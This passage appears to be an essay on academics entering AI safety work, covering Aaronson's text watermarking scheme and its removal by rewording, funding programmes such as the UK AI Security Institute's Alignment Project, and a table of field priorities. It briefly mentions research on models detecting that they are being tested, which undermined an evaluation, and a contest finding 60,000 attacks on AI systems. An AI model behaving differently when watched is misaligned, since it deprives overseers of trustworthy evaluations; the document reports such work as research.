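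Academics can also bring a field's skills into safety by changing jobs. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on randomised smoothing and α,β-CROWN, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in August 2024. He became the committee's chair the following month, when OpenAI made it more independent and gave it the power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Neither method can show that OpenAI's models are safe, so he is more likely to contribute his experience of how defences fail.

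Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, initially for a year but eventually for about two. His best-known project there was a way to mark text written by a language model. A model normally chooses each word at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. Under Aaronson's scheme, a secret key assigns every possible next word a number that looks random, and the program favours words with high numbers while keeping the original probabilities. Readers don't notice the mark, but anyone with the key can detect it because the numbers for the words in the text are too high on average to be chance.

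The idea relies on pseudorandom functions, a standard tool of cryptography and complexity theory, so it is a clear case of a researcher bringing a method from his own field. Its effect was limited, because rewording the text can remove the watermark and OpenAI still hadn't released the tool two years after Aaronson arrived.

Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist at Harvard and the author of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, joined OpenAI at the start of 2024. He co-wrote the company's paper on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. That method needs little complexity theory, so OpenAI seems to have benefited more from his general research ability than from the techniques of his field.

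Three famous cases show that academic training can matter to safety in ways that counts of papers or citations would miss, but they don't show how often such moves happen or how much they achieve. Under Leech's rule, the work these three people did at OpenAI belongs to the explicit community, although universities trained them. A university can also lose a teacher to such a move, at least for a time.

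### Paying academics to work on safety

Funders can also pay academics to work on safety in their current jobs. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. One recipient was Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who studied how AI systems could explain what they do.

The US National Science Foundation began its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023, with a planned budget of $20 million, to support the design of learning systems that can be shown, with high confidence, to be safe. It announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, was a partner and provided part of the money. This fits Transformer's observation that US federal agencies have had limited interest in alignment research, since even this programme had help from a donor that already backed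 the field.

The Alignment Project is the largest of the three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, so about one application in 13 succeeded. The funding had by then grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

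The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is unusually close to a direct test of whether people in adjacent fields can help with AI safety when paid to. Its call for applications invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the institute said it had deliberately chosen areas that the safety community underrates. These include cryptography, complexity theory, game theory and probabilistic methods, according to Research Connect's funding guide, *AISI Alignment Project*.

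The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead one of the projects. They study how rules and information affect what people do, and are now applying that work to AI systems. Part of their project is about memory. A developer can deliberately make an AI forget something, which may make it possible to shape its behaviour in ways that wouldn't work with people.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose results follow a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. They will also check whether a related change makes training faster and improves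 performance. If it does, the grant could help capabilities as well as safety.

Some of the money went to people already in the field, such as Yoshua Bengio, through his non-profit LawZero. Another grant supports five researchers at Germany's ELLIS Institute Tübingen for two years. According to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, they will study how models detect that they are being tested, the problem that undermined Apollo's results.

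Steven, the reader who doubted academics' advantage, warned that a university given money for a professorship in AGI safety might spend it on what its professors were doing anyway and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. He was less worried about grants for particular projects, because funders can judge those on their merits. The Alignment Project funds projects, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants explain how their work would make AI safer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, grant holders can also get computing power and an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. This helps make up for academia's shortage of computing power and its supervisors' limited knowledge of alignment. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Kolter and Bengio among the project's advisers. Shlegeris is also an adviser,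 despite his doubts about how much academics contribute.

It is too early to judge the results, because the institute announced the first grants in February 2026, seven months after the launch, and the two-year projects will probably run into 2028. Future funding is also uncertain. In February the institute promised a second round for the summer, but by August it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Professors therefore can't rely on the programme to fund a doctoral student for four years.

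The government funding is also fairly small. The institute's website listed over £27 million in awards by August, or around £450,000 a project. That is less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving alone has given to work on advanced AI since January 2024, and far below the cost of training one leading model. Companies supply part of the money, including OpenAI, which says its contribution doesn't influence which projects the institute selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

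### Which fields people now ask for

Bengio and colleagues set their priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies, government institutes and universities. Many of the priorities belong to neighbouring fields. The table shows what they want from six of these fields and how far they say each still has to go.

| Field | What they want from it | What is still missing |
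|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attack | One contest found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems in public use |
| Multi-agent systems | AI agents that cooperate safely and resist hostile ones | Nobody has yet adapted the known techniques to the most capable models |
| Formal verification | Proofs about code written by AI and about measures to contain AI | Proofs can't yet give strong assurance about how leading systems behave |
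| Interpretability | Signs of deception or other harmful behaviour inside a model | Newer methods may be no more useful than simple ones |
| Cognitive science | Predictions of how a model will behave in new situations | The results may never be strong enough to verify safety |
| Safety engineering | Checks on whole organisations, as in aviation and nuclear power | Few AI companies undergo such audits |

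The list supports Leech's view that these fields are relevant, since companies and governments helped to write it. But academics also had a large say. Eight of the 14 steering committee members are listed under a university or Mila, and people tend to think their own subjects matter. The list is weaker evidence that the fields already contribute much, because its last column mostly describes what they can't yet do.

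More research won't solve every problem on the list. Bengio and colleagues believe that developers could have prevented some recent incidents with established methods, such as testing for weaknesses and monitoring deployed systems. Where a company has a suitable method but doesn't apply it, stronger incentives or better management would help more than another academic paper.
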